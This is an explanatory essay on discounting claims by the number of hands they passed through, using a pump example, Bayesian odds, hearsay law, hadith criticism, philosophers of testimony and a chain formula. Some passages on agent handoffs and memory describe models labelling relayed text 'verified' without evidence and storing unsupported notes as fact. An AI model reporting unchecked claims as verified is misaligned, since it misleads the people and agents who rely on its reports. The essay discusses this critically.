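# How AI agents should discount claims according to how many hands they passed through

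## What does it mean for a claim to have passed through several hands?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, searching the web, reading files, running other software and acting on the results. It observes very little of the world directly. Most of what it takes to be true comes from statements, often statements about other statements. For example, it may rely on a note it made a week ago from a summary of a web page that quoted a press release.

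Long before AI, people had to decide how far to believe a claim given the route it took to reach them, and courts have rules for this. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) describes how Muslim scholars handled the sayings of the Prophet Muhammad, which circulated through ever longer chains of narrators after his death in 632. The scholars attached to each saying the full list of people who had transmitted it, and they graded every person on the list. Language models bring the problem back on a larger scale because they can copy, shorten and reword a claim with almost no effort.

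Suppose an engineer at a waterworks sees that a pump has failed. She tells a colleague, adding that she has not yet checked the power supply. The colleague repeats the news to the editor of the company newsletter, who prints it. A language model summarises the newsletter. An agent that orders spare parts then reads the summary, in which the only line on the matter is "the pump has failed".

The engineer's observation is the root of the claim, the observation or record from which every later report descends. A report is any statement of the claim by a person, a document or a model. The colleague, the newsletter and the summarising model are relays, because they pass the claim on without having observed the fact. Each relay is one "hand". Depth is the number of relays between the root and the report the agent receives, so the summary has a depth of three. The engineer does not count, because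 she saw the pump, and the agent does not count until it tells somebody else. Other writers count differently. Raja says an answer from an AI-maintained knowledge base has passed through "at least four hands", counting the original source as one. If that source observed the fact itself, the depth is at least three.

Lineage is the record of which report came from which, back to the root. Here, the summary came from a newsletter, the newsletter got the claim from a colleague, and the colleague got it from an engineer. Provenance is the wider term for where a claim came from, and includes the root, the lineage and whoever handled the claim on the way. The agent has only one line of text, with none of this information. Fidelity is how closely a relayed claim keeps the content and caveats of its source. The line keeps the content well but leaves out the remark about the power supply. That remark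 matters because a working pump also stops when it has no power, so the agent may order a new pump when the waterworks needs an electrician.

Everything after the engineer's own account is hearsay. In *LaunderBench*, a test of how language models handle the origins of claims, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) define testimony as a report from a source that directly established the fact, and hearsay as a report that has passed through at least one intermediary that did not establish it. They point out that "X told me" fits both cases. The colleague and the editor can each say it, and only the lineage shows that the colleague heard the claim from a witness and the editor did not.

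Hearsay has a different meaning in law. Rule 801 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, in the University of Iowa's *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)*, defines it as a statement made outside the current trial or hearing that a party offers as evidence for the truth of what the statement asserts. The engineer's own signed note about the pump can therefore be hearsay, even though nobody relayed it. Rule 805 is more relevant to chains of claims. It admits hearsay within hearsay only if each part of the combined statement falls under an exception, so a court has to examine each link separately.

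### A long chain and many copies

Suppose a second newsletter, from a trade association, copies the item from the first, and the agent finds both this copy and the summary. It then has two reports of the failed pump, each at depth three, but still only one root, because nobody besides the original observer has looked at the pump.

Any relay may have distorted a claim, so greater depth is a reason to lower confidence. Repetition doesn't justify raising confidence if every copy comes from the same source. An agent can handle one of these problems well and still mishandle the other. It might discount long chains carefully, yet treat ten colleagues at depth one as independent sources when they all heard the claim from the same engineer at the same meeting. Or it might refuse to count copies as extra evidence, yet take the last relay's wording at face value.

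Jiao and colleagues build test cases that show both problems. In a linear case, each page cites the one before it, back to a single origin. In a star, every page cites the origin directly, so there is much repetition but little depth. In what they call fake corroboration, two chains look separate but end at the same page. An agent that has two newsletters and no record of where their claims came from is in roughly this position.

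*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) contrasts two groups of three analysts who all predict that a company will default on its debts. In the first group, one analyst has looked at the audited accounts, another at payment records from the company's banks, and the third at interviews with its suppliers. The analysts in the second group give different and detailed arguments, but all of them rely on the same credit-rating report. Both groups produce three reports and perhaps the same vote, but only the first offers real corroboration, because its reports draw on three sources rather than one. Bara therefore keeps separate counts of agents, reports and roots (the underlying sources). The wording of the reports is a poor guide to the number of roots, because separate observations can yield nearly identical sentences and retellings of one observation can look unrelated.

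Even reports from two original sources may not be independent. Reports are independent if their errors are unrelated, given whether the claim is true. Suppose an engineer sees a motionless pump and concludes that it is broken. A technician who walked past the same pump would be a second witness, but a dead power supply would mislead them both. A technician who opened the casing and found a broken shaft would provide much stronger evidence.

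### Four reasons for doubt

An agent reading the summary has four reasons to doubt it, and each calls for a different check. The original source may be weak, someone who passed the claim on may have changed it, someone may have left out a caveat, or someone may have counted copies of the claim as independent confirmations.

A claim with a weak original source remains poorly supported even if everyone who passes it on repeats it accurately. Jiao and colleagues illustrate this with an invented place, Veramoor. Every page about it gives 1204 as the year of its founding, and the chain of citations ends at an anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. The year was copied perfectly and may even be right, but checking the pages against one another can't make it better supported than the original guess.

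People who distrust a long chain usually worry that the claim's content has changed along the way. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, classify changes by asking whether the original claim implies the new version and whether the new version implies the original. If both hold, the two versions are equivalent. Suppose the original claim is that the pump at the waterworks has failed. "The pump failed because of a worn bearing" implies the original and adds to it, so the claim has expanded. "Some equipment at the waterworks has failed" follows from the original but keeps only part of it, so the claim has contracted. A new version may also contradict the original ("the pump is running normally") or lose it altogether ("the waterworks is reviewing its maintenance").

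A dropped caveat is harder to notice because every remaining word may be faithful to the source. The newsletter accurately reports what the engineer said about the pump but leaves out her warning about how far to trust it. Cutting a "probably" makes the claim stronger, but it also makes the text shorter, so a person or agent trying to relay the claim briefly has a reason to cut it.

Double counting is the mistake of adding up copies of a claim as if they were separate confirmations. If two newsletters repeat one engineer's claim, an agent that treats them as two witnesses will be more confident than it should be, even if the engineer is excellent and both newsletters are accurate.

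### One calculation

Calculating an increase in confidence takes some arithmetic. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives an everyday example: a speaker may be fairly confident that she will live until her next conference talk and less confident that the talk will go well. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 20% is odds of 1 to 4.

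The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a report. It is the probability of getting that report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) derives the rule that the old odds times the likelihood ratio give the new odds.

Suppose the agent starts with a credence of 20% that the pump has failed. (All the figures for the pump are invented.) The engineer would report a failure 80% of the time if the pump had failed, and 5% of the time if it had not, so her likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 5, or 16. If she reports a failure, the agent multiplies its odds of 1 to 4 by 16, which gives 4 to 1, or a credence of 80%.

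Multiplying odds becomes addition in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, a tutorial, uses logarithms to base 2, so that each doubling of the odds adds one unit, or "bit". Five independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, raise a credence from 50% to 67, 80, 89, 94 and then 97%. The percentage steps shrink as the credence nears certainty, but the reports are equally strong, and each adds exactly one bit. In the pump example, the agent starts at −2 bits, the engineer adds 4, and the agent ends at +2.

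With the relays included, a mix-up between pumps or a garbled conversation may have produced the claim in the summary. Suppose the summary would report a failure 72% of the time if the pump had failed and 18% of the time if it had not. The likelihood ratio then drops to 4, or 2 bits. The drop depends on how often the relays err and in which direction. Suppose also that the summary and the second newsletter both reproduce the first newsletter exactly, so the second newsletter adds nothing once the agent has the summary.

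| What the agent has | Bits added | Log-odds | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 0 | −2 | 20% |
| The engineer's own report | 4 | +2 | 80% |
| The summary | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| The summary and the copied newsletter, correctly counted as one | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| The summary and the copied newsletter, wrongly counted as two | 2 + 2 | +2 | 80% |
| The summary and an independent inspection as reliable as the engineer's | 2 + 4 | +4 | 94% |

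In the fifth row, the agent correctly discounts the claim for the chain it passed through, but then lets a copy of the claim raise its confidence to what it would be if the engineer had spoken to it directly. An agent therefore needs one rule that lowers confidence for distortion and another that prevents repetition from raising it.

The same row is an example of bad calibration. An agent is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often its claims turn out to be true, so about four in five of the claims it gives 80% should be true. An agent that double counts in this way will give 80% to claims that are true half the time.

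### Where agents meet relayed claims

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, counts retrieved documents, stored memories and messages between agents among the things worth tracing. It also distinguishes what influenced an agent from what supports its conclusion. For example, a false note in memory can cause an action without supporting any conclusion.

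The most familiar setting is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the web or a collection of documents when a question arrives and places the passages it finds in the model's input. The model can then use facts in its answer that were not in its training data. But the summary and the second newsletter would appear as two separate documents, with nothing to show that they are related unless one happened to cite the other. Jiao and colleagues list the clues that a working system would have to use. Links and quotations show copying directly, publication dates show its direction, and similar wording suggests copying when no link survives. Any of these clues can be missing or wrong, so a reconstruction of who copied whom is an estimate.

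Agents also relay claims to themselves. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on long tasks an agent replaces its earlier history with a summary. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide published by Anthropic, calls such a summary "lossy by design". In its example, an agent read eight long reviews of research on ageing, and a summary of about 2,800 tokens (words or pieces of words) replaced some 330,000. Of the six facts that He checked, the summary kept the three central ones and lost the three figures from appendix tables. This was a single run, and He chose the appendix figures expecting them to be lost, so it illustrates the loss but does not measure how common it is.

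Notes that an agent stores for later tasks carry a further risk, because the agent may no longer have access to the original conversation when it uses them and may treat them as established fact. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, audited 400 such notes from two collections of conversations. Between 17 and 21% had no adequate support even after a search of the earlier history. Some notes leave out a qualification, and others join two true facts with a "because" that nobody had established. The citations were often faulty too. Of the notes that looked unsupported by their own citations, nearly 60% had support elsewhere in the history.

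*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that an agent's memory must keep first-hand observations apart from the claims of untrusted agents. An agent also needs to record its judgements about sources. The instructions for a forecasting agent in *AlphaBet* (2026) warn that its reasoning does not carry over from step to step. If the agent notices that three articles all cite one press release, it must write this in its notes to have it available at the next step.

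The remaining setting is messages between agents. In a handoff, one model or component passes its result to the next, and in many systems the receiver gets only the text. Cao and Dou reproduce this with a row of five models. Each receives only the previous model's text and must write a "concise verified summary" for the next, although none has any new evidence with which to verify anything. Handoffs can multiply reports as well as lengthen chains. Bara describes systems in which a coordinating agent sends one source to several others and then combines their answers. If the source is the newsletter, the coordinator gets back several reports of a failed pump, which are copies it has created itself.

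## Does a claim lose credibility just by being passed on?

The English philosopher John Locke gave the best-known argument that a claim loses credibility by being passed on, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689). He started from the English courts' rule that an attested copy of a record counted as proof but a copy of that copy did not, however credible the people who vouched for it. Locke had never heard anyone object to this rule, and he drew from it the general principle that testimony has less force "the further off it is from the original truth", by which he meant the thing itself. A credible man's testimony about what he knows is good proof, but it is weaker when an equally credible man repeats it, and weaker still when someone repeats the repetition. By this principle, the engineer's account of the failed pump is stronger evidence than her colleague's, the colleague's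 is stronger than the newsletter's, and the newsletter's is stronger than the summary's, before considering how careful any of them was.

Locke also held that "no probability can rise higher than its first original". A claim that rests on one witness is only as credible as that witness, even if hundreds of later writers cite it. He was criticizing people who think an opinion is more certain because authors have repeated it for a thousand years. Locke's most direct opponents accept this limit but deny that a claim loses credibility each time it is passed on.

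Locke's reasons for believing that claims lose credibility as they are passed on go beyond the courtroom rule. Passion, self-interest, carelessness and misunderstanding can all lead one man to misquote another, and anyone who has checked a few citations knows how little a quotation deserves trust when the original is missing. These are all errors in transmission, so they don't explain why repeating a claim accurately should weaken it. Locke's evidence therefore supports only a narrower principle, that a claim loses credibility when it passes through hands that might have distorted it.

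Locke accepted some claims that had passed through many hands. Earlier in the same chapter, he wrote that nobody can help believing a general named Julius Caesar lived in Rome some 1,700 years earlier and beat Pompey in battle, since reputable historians report it and no writer contradicts them.

### Caesar and the copyists

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume argued that believing something means having a lively idea of it. The liveliness comes from an original impression, such as something seen, and a little of it is lost at every step of reasoning. Hume applied this theory to ancient history in the section *Of Unphilosophical Probability* (Standard Ebooks edition). News of an event passed through many mouths before the first historian wrote it down, and every later copy of his book added another step. On this theory, the evidence for all ancient history should have vanished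 by now or be disappearing. Yet Hume thought it contrary to common sense that posterity could ever doubt Caesar's existence, as long as learning and printing continued.

Hume's answer was that the steps are all alike, since each new edition depends on the fidelity of printers and copyists. Someone who understands one step understands them all, so they can follow the whole chain without considering each link and lose hardly any conviction. Mattey, in *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, points out that on Hume's account a chain of dissimilar steps would lose its force. The pump summary came through a chain of dissimilar steps. A conversation, an editor's rewriting and a model's summary go wrong in different ways, so a reason to trust one of them is no reason to trust the next.

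As it stands, this is mostly psychology. It explains why people do not feel their belief in Caesar weaken, which leaves open whether they ought to. A thousand copyists who all make the same rare kind of mistake will still corrupt a text. Hume also limited his answer to history that begins as "an entire proof". If every link were merely probable, he conceded, repeated losses would destroy any conviction in the end. (George Hooper, an English clergyman, had already tried in 1699 to calculate the loss at each hand.)

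But a better argument, close to Hume's, is that if the steps are alike, a reader can find out how reliable they are by checking a few, comparing one edition with the edition it came from and counting the mistakes, and then apply the result to the steps that nobody can check. That gives the reader a reason to go on believing, not just a tendency to. In *Conspiracies and Lyes*, Faulkner (1998) draws a related distinction between testimony that has passed through many hands and "fossilised" testimony, which survives in its original form as writing or a recording. He suggests that people today can know from Plato that Socrates waited a month in prison for a sacred ship to return from Delos. Plato's text has had a great many copyists, but their job was to reproduce his words, not to retell the story.

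*On Certainty on the Foundations of History as a Discipline* (Hamilton, 2022) sets out Elizabeth Anscombe's objection to Hume's account of historical belief. Hume described a reader who starts from the letters on a page and reasons back, report by report, to the people who saw Caesar die. Anscombe replied that hardly anyone believes in Caesar that way. People believe that a chain of records goes back to his time, but they do not infer the facts by working through its links. She imagined an inscription in which Augustus confesses to having invented Julius Caesar. It could hardly count as evidence against Caesar's existence, because so much other history depends on his existence that, without it, historians would have nothing left by which to judge the inscription.

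The philosopher C. A. J. Coady rejected the principle of decay in his book *Testimony* (1992). An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* cites him in connection with Anscombe's view that facts such as Caesar's assassination help to confirm the accuracy of the historical chain, rather than the chain confirming the facts. Burnyeat explains in *How do I know?*, a review of the book, that Coady's wider target was the idea that everybody must acquire knowledge alone. Plato had held that only an eyewitness can know who committed a crime, so a jury that convicts the right man after hearing the witnesses still does not know that he did it. Coady answered that people have the time and means to check very little of what they hear, and that they usually check it against something else they have heard. Applied to long chains, this answer makes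 a general principle of decay awkward to hold, because what anyone knows about the mistakes of ancient scribes itself comes through long chains of editions, catalogues and teachers.

These objections work well for Caesar but much less well for the pump. Historians judge many other claims by what they know of Caesar, whereas almost no other claim depends on whether the pump has failed. When a claim arrives by a single chain and supports nothing else, its credibility depends entirely on how reliable that chain is. Anscombe herself allowed that an obscure historical figure might turn out to be a myth.

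### Knowledge that arrives undiminished

In *Content Preservation* (1993), Tyler Burge argued that testimony can pass on a belief with all of its support. He compared it to memory in a long proof. A mathematician who proves a step in the morning and relies on it in the afternoon has no less reason to accept it, because memory keeps the result available without adding anything to the proof. Malmgren (2006), in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, describes how Burge extends this to speakers and hearers. The hearer receives the speaker's warrant for a belief, meaning whatever entitles her to hold it, at its original strength. This requires that the hearer be entitled to rely on his own understanding of the words and on the speaker's rationality, and that he have no reason to distrust either. Burge holds that hearers have both entitlements by default.

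By the same reasoning, a warrant that survives one handover at full strength can survive fifty. But Burge is describing chains in which every link works, while Locke was worried about links where something may have gone wrong. They disagree about whether a claim loses credibility even when it is passed on perfectly, though they could still agree about the newsletter.

Malmgren objects to Burge's claim that testimony can pass on knowledge whose justification doesn't depend on the senses. She argues that seeing or hearing the words is part of the justification. To learn from the engineer that the pump has failed, her colleague needs a warranted belief that she said so, and this belief depends on his hearing. Malmgren is not writing about long chains, but if she is right, each new hearer must also be right about what the last person said. The risk of error is tiny in a quiet room, but it recurs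 at every link.

Elizabeth Fricker also thinks that knowledge can pass from speaker to hearer, but only if the speaker knows the fact too. If the speaker also took it on trust, somebody further back must know it in another way, for instance by having seen it. In *Unreliable Testimony*, Fricker adds that the hearer needs an effective filter, because lies and honest mistakes are common enough that anyone might easily meet one. The filter is a way of processing testimony, not necessarily conscious, that would have stopped the hearer from believing the false reports she might easily have met. A chain of any length can meet these conditions, but they must hold for every hearer along it.

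A claim can also lose all its evidential value in passing through one honest speaker. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a case from Fred Dretske, in which a wine expert can recognise both Medocs and Chiantis. He knows that Medocs come from Bordeaux but wrongly believes that Chiantis do too. While drinking a Medoc, he tells a novice, correctly, that the wine is a Bordeaux. Dretske concludes that the expert knows this but the novice does not, because the expert would have said the same about a Chianti. If the wine had to be one or the other, the expert's statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the novice's credence. Dretske's conclusion assumes that the expert's mistake about Chiantis undermines the novice's knowledge but not the expert's.

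### Hearers who know more than the speaker

Jennifer Lackey argues that people can learn something from a speaker who does not know it. The newer entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, under the same title, sets out her cases. In one, Stella, a creationist schoolteacher, has read the textbooks on evolution but does not believe them. She still tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, and the pupils believe her. Lackey argues that they come to know this even though Stella, who does not believe it, does not know it herself.

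In another case, an eye doctor warns Persia that the drops he has given her will make her sight unreliable for three hours. He is usually right, but this time he is wrong. Persia ignores him, sees a badger in the car park and believes her eyes. She has a good reason to doubt her sight, so her belief lacks justification. Later she tells her friend Fred about the badger. Fred has never heard of the eye drops and has good reasons to trust Persia. Lackey concludes that Fred knows there was a badger, although Persia does not.

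A defender of transmission can treat Stella as a conduit. The biologists behind the textbook knew about *Homo erectus*, and their knowledge reached the pupils through her. This preserves the view that knowledge is transmitted along the chain as a whole, but it concedes that a relay in the middle need not know what it relays. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry answers a similar case, in which a student stops believing he lives on Elm Street because he worries that he may be dreaming, yet still gives that address when asked. The entry argues that either he takes the doubts seriously and is only pretending to make an honest assertion, or he finds them suspect and knows his address after all.

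Fred's case is harder to explain away, because nobody before Persia knew about the badger. A defender would have to say that a warning Fred never heard still keeps him from knowing, or that Persia knew despite being unreasonable. Neither reply is absurd or obviously right.

Locke's ceiling still holds in these cases if the "first original" is the observation and not the observer's opinion of it. Persia's eyes were working, and Fred's belief is no better supported than a sighting by working eyes. Her story is also an odd example of a dropped caveat, because the doctor's warning she left out when she told Fred about the badger was mistaken, and he was better off without it. The engineer's remark about the power supply might have been needless too, but an agent that never sees the remark can't find out.

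If Lackey is right about relays, we can ask whether a language model is a good relay without first settling whether it believes or knows anything. Her remaining case is about the hearer. Quinn is so infatuated with Kevin that he would believe anything Kevin said. When Kevin truthfully says that he is moving to Brooklyn, Quinn believes him. Lackey denies that Quinn knows it, because no amount of contrary evidence would have changed his mind. An agent that accepts whatever text it receives has the same defect, even when the text comes from somebody who knows it to be true.

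### The hearer at the fifth remove

Suppose news of the pump reaches a woman through a chain of five people. She knows the man who told her, but not who the other four were or whether the first of them spoke to a witness.

Some philosophers, called reductionists, hold that a listener may believe a speaker only if she has positive reasons to think his testimony reliable, and that these reasons must not themselves rest on testimony. Others, called non-reductionists, hold that she may believe him unless she has a reason not to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* traces the dispute to Hume and Thomas Reid. Hume thought that people trust witnesses only because they have found that reports usually match the facts. Reid replied that if trust came from experience, it would grow with experience, but children trust more than adults do despite having less experience.

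Global reductionists ask only for evidence that testimony in general is reliable. The woman may have plenty, but most of it will concern firsthand reports. Fricker objected that testimony has no single reliability to measure, because people are very reliable about the music they like and much less so about politics. The same objection applies to the number of hands a claim has passed through. A lifetime of mostly true statements from people who saw what they were describing is poor evidence about statements at fifth hand.

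Local reductionists want reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. If the woman knows only that the man repeats things accurately, she can believe that the fourth relay said the pump had failed, but she has no reason to trust the fourth relay. She should therefore suspend judgement or shift her credence very little. If she has also checked many of the man's earlier stories against the facts, and most were true however they had reached him, she has a reason to trust the whole chain without knowing any other link in it. A newspaper's readers can be in this position.

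Non-reductionism seems to let her believe the report more readily, because nobody has given her a reason to doubt the chain. On Burge's version, she has the original witness's warrant if every link held and inherits none if one failed, but she cannot tell which happened. That may be a correct account of knowledge, but it is little use as advice, because she would believe the report in both cases. Fricker's filter would not help her either, because the report could have reached her in exactly the same words even if the second relay had confused two pumps.

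Critics think that non-reductionism makes people gullible, since it seems to permit believing an anonymous blogger. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reserves the default of trust for simple matters that a speaker can easily know, such as the time or the way to a petrol station. It notes that people accept even a stranger's driving directions less readily when they are complicated. The default fits fifth-hand news badly, because the person passing it on was in no position to know whether it was true. Some non-reductionists also require hearers to watch for reasons to doubt, and being fifth-hand is plausibly such a reason. If so, both reductionists and non-reductionists would tell the hearer to find out about the unknown people in the chain or believe the claim only tentatively.

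The non-reductionist and the local reductionist disagree when the hearer does not know how many hands a claim has passed through. The non-reductionist may then let her believe it, while the local reductionist still requires grounds for believing it. An agent with one unsourced line of text is in this situation, so the reductionist's demand is safer.

### How courts and hadith critics handle chains

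Under Rule 805, American federal courts admit hearsay within hearsay only if each statement in the chain qualifies for an exception to the rule against hearsay. Suppose a waterworks pump fails and floods a shop, and the owner sues. A county inspector's report quotes the waterworks' log, which quotes a passer-by who told the clerk that water was pouring out of the pump house. The report may qualify as the findings of an official investigation, and the log as a record that the business routinely keeps. The passer-by's words may qualify if she described the water while looking at it or immediately afterwards. If she only mentioned it the next morning, that exception doesn't cover her words, however careful the clerk and the inspector were.

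Rule 805 sets no maximum number of links, and it doesn't add up the small doubts that remain at links that qualify for a hearsay exception. Five barely acceptable statements are therefore admitted as easily as one, though a jury may still give them little weight. The exceptions mostly rest on reasons to expect accuracy. For example, someone who describes what is in front of her has had little time to forget it or make something up. But admissibility is not purely a measure of credibility, because the hearsay rule also protects the other side's chance to cross-examine whoever made the statement.

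These courts no longer follow the rule from which Locke generalised. Under Rule 1003 of the same federal rules, a duplicate is as admissible as the original unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity or admitting the copy would be unfair in the circumstances. A duplicate here means a copy made by a process, such as photography, that reproduces the original accurately. A photocopier is less likely to skip a line than a clerk copying by hand. The change makes sense if a copy of a copy was less reliable only because each round of copying could introduce errors.

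Hadith critics, the scholars who graded the narrators of Muhammad's sayings, examined links even more closely. A sound saying needed an unbroken chain of honest and accurate narrators, and it had to be free of hidden defects and of conflict with stronger reports. Biographical dictionaries recorded where and when narrators had lived and with whom they had studied, so a critic could work out whether a man could have met the person he quoted. The ninth-century collector al-Bukhari wanted evidence that the two had met, while another great collector of that century, Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj, accepted contemporaries who could have met. Critics also watched for narrators who hid an intermediary by writing that a saying came "from" somebody earlier in the chain.

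They treated mass transmission, or *tawatur*, separately. If so many people had passed on a report at every stage that they could not have agreed on a falsehood, scholars took it as certain and did not grade the individuals. The words "at every stage" are strict. A great many later narrators transmitted the famous saying that actions are judged by intentions, but a single narrator carried it at each of the first four stages. Critics rated it sound, yet did not count it as mass-transmitted. This is Locke's ceiling again, applied centuries before he stated it. (Whether the many transmitters were really independent is a further question.)

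A list of the people who passed on a claim is itself a claim that someone passed on, and people can invent one. The historian Joseph Schacht argued in 1950 that later jurists had extended many chains of transmission backwards to reach more authoritative figures. An agent should remember that even a tidy record of a claim's history may be wrong.

### What the number of hands measures

None of this shows that passing a claim on is enough to weaken it. If a link preserves what it carries, as a photocopier nearly does, adding another such link barely weakens the claim. Someone who passes a claim on can even strengthen it. If the newsletter's editor knows the waterworks well and throws out every item she finds implausible, her printing this one is some evidence for it. But she is drawing on her own knowledge, and Locke had in mind people who merely repeat what they have heard. A relay that has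 only the previous report to go on cannot add evidence about the pump.

Most relays are less faithful than a photocopier, and the recipient can seldom inspect them. The number of relays is then useful evidence, because each one could have introduced a mistake. Hadith critics prized short chains for this reason, even though they also graded every narrator. But the number is only a rough guide, since one hurried editor may introduce more errors than three careful copyists. Because it matters only as a sign of possible errors, it should count for less as an agent learns more about the relays themselves. If an agent learns that two of the three relays behind a summary copied their source word for word, it only has to consider mistakes by the third. If it learns nothing about them, it has to rely on the number of relays, if it knows that, and on how often relays of that kind make mistakes.

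## How large should the discount for each hand be?

George Hooper, in *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony* (1699), worked out the loss at each hand by treating certainty as money. Suppose a man hears that he has come into £1,200, and trusts the reporter enough that he would pay at most £200 to insure against the news being false. The news is then worth £1,000 to him, or five sixths of what it would be worth if it were certain. If it reached him through a second, equally reliable reporter, it is worth five sixths of £1,000, and a third would take away another sixth of what is left.

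Hooper saw that this works like compound interest in reverse. At 6% interest, a sum due in twelve years is worth about half its face value today. Likewise, if each reporter passes on 100/106 (about 94%) of the certainty he received, a story has about a 50% chance of being true after twelve reporters. If each passes on 100/101 (about 99%), it takes seventy reporters to fall that far.

For witnesses who report the same claim side by side, he multiplied the doubts instead. If each witness gives 5/6 of certainty, two witnesses leave 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36 in doubt, so together they give 35/36 of certainty. Three give 215/216.

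Hooper used these rules to compare oral and written tradition. He supposed that an oral story changes hands every twenty years and keeps 100/106 of its credibility each time, so its credibility falls to half after 240 years. A written copy might last a century or two, and he supposed that each copying preserves 100/101. The credibility of a single line of copies would then take at least 7,000 years to fall to half. Writing lasts longer because it changes hands less often and each copying introduces fewer mistakes. Hooper's paper appeared anonymously, and its purpose was partly religious. In *Letter 0601* of Hans Sloane's correspondence, Gibson submitted it for a friend and complained that a recent article in the same journal had helped "Deists and Atheists".

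The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace later used the same multiplication in a popular essay. He wrote that if a story passes through twenty witnesses who are each 90% reliable, the probability that it is true falls below one eighth.

### What the multiplication leaves out

Multiplying reliabilities gives the probability that nobody along the chain made a mistake. If ten people are each right 95% of the time, there is a 60% chance that all ten were right. But the claim may be true even if one of them was wrong, so this is not the probability that the claim is true.

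The difference is clearest in a very long chain. After a hundred such people, the product is 0.6%. If an agent used this as its credence in the report, hearing that the pump had failed would make it almost sure that the pump was working, and hearing that the pump was working would make it almost sure of a failure. A report that has lost all its value should leave the agent's belief unchanged.

Hooper's rule for concurrent witnesses has a similar fault. Under it, ten witnesses who are each worth half a certainty together give a claim a probability of 1,023/1,024. But if "half" means that each is right half the time on a yes-or-no question, their agreement is no evidence at all. Prevost and Lhuilier, in *Mémoire sur l’application du Calcul des probabilités à la valeur du témoignage* (1797), traced the error to cases the rule should not count, in which two witnesses agree on such a question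 but only one is right. If each witness is right five times in six, and the claim was as likely as not before they spoke, their agreement gives it a probability of 25/26, whereas Hooper's rule gives 35/36.

### A chain of yes-or-no messages

A simple model corrects the rule for chains. The message is either "failed" or "working", and each link flips it with probability *e*. The engineer is the first link, because she can misread the pump, so a report at depth three has four links.

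Let *p*ₙ be the probability that the message is right after *n* links. The next message can be right in two ways. Either the last one was right and the new link kept it, or the last one was wrong and the new link happened to flip it back:

*p*ₙ₊₁ = (1 − *e*)*p*ₙ + *e*(1 − *p*ₙ)

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives

*p*ₙ₊₁ − ½ = (1 − 2*e*)(*p*ₙ − ½)

So each link multiplies the message's lead over a coin toss by 1 − 2*e*. Before the first link there is only the fact itself, so *p*₀ = 1 and the lead is ½. After *n* links,

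*p*ₙ = (1 + (1 − 2*e*)ⁿ) / 2

Prevost and Lhuilier had this formula in 1797, and noted its odd consequence that a lie about a lie restores the truth. Jackson, Malladi and McAdams use it in *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (2026) to study how people learn from news that has passed through several others.

Suppose now that the agent, before hearing any report, puts the chance of a failure at 10%, and that each link errs 5% of the time. In 1,000 such cases, the pump has failed in 100 and is working in 900. The engineer correctly reports 95 of the failures and wrongly reports a failure in 45 of the cases where the pump is working, so 95 of her 140 reports of failure are true, or 68%. After five links, about 80 true reports of failure and 184 false ones arrive, so 30% are true. After ten links, about 67 true reports and 293 false ones arrive, so 19% are true.

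| Links | Chance the message is right | Evidence for a failure, in bits | Credence | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 4.25 | 68% | 95% |
| 2 | 90.5% | 3.25 | 51% | 90% |
| 5 | 79.5% | 1.96 | 30% | 77% |
| 10 | 67.4% | 1.05 | 19% | 60% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 0.35 | 12% | 36% |
| 50 | 50.3% | 0.01 | 10% | 8% |

The product rule gives far too high a credence for most of the table because it doesn't account for how rare failures are. By fifty links, the credence it gives is too low because it has fallen below the one the agent started with.

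Each additional link removes the same share of the remaining lead over a coin toss, here a tenth. The discount therefore shrinks with each link when measured in percentage points or bits. The second link removes a whole bit, and the tenth removes about an eighth of one.

### Why a relay cannot add evidence

Even a clever relay cannot recover any of this loss if it has only the previous message to work from. Mutual information measures how much, on average, learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. According to the data-processing inequality, if the summary depends on the pump only through the engineer's report, it cannot have more mutual information with the pump than her report did.

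In the example, the agent starts with 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the pump. (These bits measure average uncertainty, not the log-odds in the table.) On average, the engineer's report removes 0.30 bits, a report after five links removes 0.10, and one after ten removes 0.03. A model can help the agent use the remaining information by clarifying or translating the text. But if the model labels the claim "verified" with nothing to verify it against, the agent learns nothing more about the pump.

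The inequality concerns averages over all the messages that might have arrived. In *Dwindling Confirmation*, the philosophers Roche and Shogenji prove a related result about a particular piece of evidence. They say that one statement confirms another if it makes the other more probable. A first statement can confirm a second, and the second a third, without the first confirming the third. For example, learning that a card is a heart makes it more likely to be a red jack, and learning that a card is a red jack makes it more likely to be a diamond, but no heart is a diamond.

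Such breaks cannot happen if each step "screens off" the earlier ones, meaning that once you know whether that step is true, the earlier ones make no further difference. Roche and Shogenji show that, under this condition, confirmation also shrinks along the chain. The newsletter is better evidence that the colleague said the pump had failed than that the engineer said so, and better evidence that the engineer said so than that the pump had failed. This holds on all thirteen main measures of confirmation they list.

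The theorem also requires that no step logically guarantees the next or follows from it. Without that condition, the proof establishes only that confirmation never grows. This weaker result allows for a perfect relay, which loses nothing, so it fits the narrower version of Locke's principle. The theorem doesn't determine the size of the loss, which may be tiny at every step.

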